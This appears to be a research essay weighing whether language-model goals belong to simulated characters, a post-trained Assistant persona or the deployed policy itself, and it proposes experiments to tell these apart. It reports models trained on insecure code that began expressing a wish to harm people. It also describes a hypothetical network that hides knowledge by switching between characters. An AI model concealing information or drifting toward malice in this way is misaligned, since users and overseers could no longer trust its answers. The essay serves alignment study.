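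Once training on outcomes stops, the policy is fixed again. If the server went back to the ordinary rules, the network would keep giving its queen away. There is still good reason to attribute a goal to the deployed policy here. Training on its own results selected the policy for what its actions achieve, and Douglas and colleagues showed that such training can correct predictor-policy incoherence, the error of choosing a move as if a weaker player would finish the game. After that correction, the early moves fit what the policy itself will do later.

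Language models are harder to judge, because someone can tell them about a change. If the prompt explains the queen rule, a base model continuing a story about a chess player will probably have the player offer the queen. The character adapts to the rule in the story, which doesn't show that the model would adapt to a change in the effects of its own words.

Changing the character corresponds to changing Maia-2's rating. A goal should disappear after this change if it belongs to the character and remain if it belongs to the deployed policy.

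### The model as a simulator

The pseudonymous writer janus argued that a language model is best understood as a simulator. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators* compares the model, which plays out texts, to physics, which plays out events according to physical law. It also retells a story in which a user asked a model a question and got a poor answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one. On janus's account, the model was at first continuing a text that contained a question, rather than trying to answer it. The new wording made it a text about an intelligent AI.

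This view does not imply a hidden actor. A reply to the post *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients* quotes janus as saying that GPT role-plays but is not a role-player, so there is no one behind the mask.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes how a predictor could produce purposeful text. It can infer from the words so far the beliefs and goals of the person who probably wrote them, and these shape what it writes next. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) concludes that a base model has no goals of its own. If a user gets threats out of it, the threats show only that its training text contained threatening characters.

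Shanahan and colleagues' best illustration is a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to think of an object. A person would pick one and stick to it, but a model can give answers that fit its earlier ones without having picked anything. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that a model's character works the same way, with many characters still possible and each exchange ruling some out.

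The strongest argument for the simulator view is that the same weights can produce characters with opposite goals, and that training to predict other people's text never rewarded the network for achieving any of those goals. The view also correctly describes Maia-2, where the input determines whose goal the predicted moves serve.

However, Shanahan and colleagues restrict their argument to base models, and most models in use have had further training. Post-trained models choose from a narrower range of topics when asked to pick one, so a regenerated reply would probably name the same object more often. A model that reasons privately before replying can also write down its choice, as Shanahan and colleagues mention.

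They also concede that the distinction between playing an agent and being one matters less when the system can send email or use other tools. An email has the same effect whether it expresses the model's goal or a character's.

### One selected character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) accepts that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and argues that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. It compares the network to an author. On this view, the goals in the Assistant's replies belong to the Assistant, as a villain's goals belong to the villain and not to the author.

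The best evidence for this view is that training also changes behaviour it doesn't target. Models trained to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people. The two have little in common as skills, but a person who slips security flaws into someone's program is more likely to be malicious. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the wider change did not appear, even though the code was essentially the same. Insecure code written on request is no sign of malice, so the results are consistent with the model inferring what kind of character would give each answer.

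Marks and colleagues describe similar evidence from GPT-4o. Researchers found an internal feature that strongly controlled this wider misbehaviour and was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

Marks and colleagues are less sure whether the Assistant accounts for everything that looks purposeful. They describe a range of possibilities, from a network that runs the Assistant like an operating system and has no aims, to an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. They think the behaviour of post-trained models outside chats is evidence against the alien agent. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file.

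Between these extremes, a simple mechanism could switch between characters. Suppose a network can produce Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about nothing after 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to produce Alice most of the time and Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Neither character lies, but the system conceals information it could give as Alice. Someone looking for a dishonest character would not find one, because the concealment comes from how the deployed policy switches between the two.

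An experiment with a coin flip comes close to the test of changing the character. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message that offers one task if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails. Heads leads to a harmless question about dice, and tails leads to a request for a program that calculates how to poison a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

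The preference held across 50 versions with different tasks and with the two sides of the coin swapped. The base model typically gave each side about 50%. Since the user was speaking, a predictor should have treated the coin as a fair one tossed by someone else, but the post-trained model's choice of side depended on what that side would lead to.

Marks and colleagues suggest several explanations for this. The network may have acquired preferences like the Assistant's, it may expect stories to turn out as the Assistant would like, or the Assistant's traits may carry over into whatever else the network writes. In *Clement Dumas's Shortform*, Dumas is drawn to the idea that the simulator produces the Assistant but is also partly under its power.

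A less interesting explanation is that developers train models hard to avoid harmful content, so the model might turn away from text that is heading towards such content, whoever is speaking. Researchers could check this with two harmless tasks, one of which the Assistant finds tedious. If the coin still favoured the other task, a general aversion to harmful text could not explain the result.

### The model's own action

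G. and Lindsey suggest that post-training may gradually lead the network to stop predicting the Assistant character and start acting as it, which they call enaction. They point out that post-training usually adjusts only the Assistant's words, and often rewards them for succeeding at a task or pleasing people rather than for being likely. A network trained this way could benefit from treating its outputs as actions that will affect its later inputs. On this view, the Assistant's goals are no longer clearly distinct from those of the deployed policy.

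Their case rests on evidence that post-trained models have lower entropy on their own text and can report inserted words. Two further results strengthen it. When they told five models to answer as a pirate, each was still least uncertain on its own pirate answers, so the effect isn't confined to the Assistant. They also kept one post-trained model and its chat format fixed and replaced the Assistant's turns with text from the much smaller Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. The model's directions for surprise and entropy changed almost as much as in the original comparison between chat and web text. Formatting alone therefore can't explain the original difference, though the smaller model's text may also have been more surprising or of lower quality.

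The main objection is that familiarity could explain much of this without any sense of acting. Post-training on text written by others was enough to produce the entropy effect, which is odd if the effect depends on a network learning that its outputs have consequences. G. also says that when the model recognises its own text, it is really recognising the Assistant, which fits easily with the character-selection view.

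Nor does recognising an action as one's own settle whose goal it serves. An actor knows perfectly well who is speaking the lines.

### Where the three views disagree

Researchers could test the simulator view in post-trained models by writing prompts that don't make clear who is speaking, asking for a choice between two outcomes, and regenerating the reply a hundred times. If the model only simulates, its choices should vary as much as the goals of the characters who might be speaking. If it keeps making the Assistant's choice, that would be harder to explain on the simulator view than on the other two, unless the text itself points to the Assistant.

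Character selection predicts that two models trained on identical answers will behave differently in unrelated conversations if the prompts made those answers a sign of bad character in one case and of obedience in the other. This is its most distinctive prediction, and it held for the models trained on insecure code. Enaction is compatible with this difference but doesn't predict it. A strict simulator view could predict it if fine-tuning works by giving the model new evidence about who is speaking, but the change in behaviour should then disappear as soon as the text points to someone else.

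A useful test of enaction would use a case where the character's supposed abilities differ from the network's real ones. Researchers could first train the network to solve a puzzle by a long method that works only if every step is right, using worked solutions by other people that never mention the Assistant. They would then offer the model a choice between that method and an easier one that works half the time.

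If the model chooses as the Assistant would, based on what people generally believe about AI assistants, the training should hardly affect which method it picks. If it treats the later steps as its own future actions, it should start to pick the longer method, even before it has seen itself succeed. Sticking with the easy method would prove little, because the model might recognise its actions as its own without yet knowing that it had become better at them.
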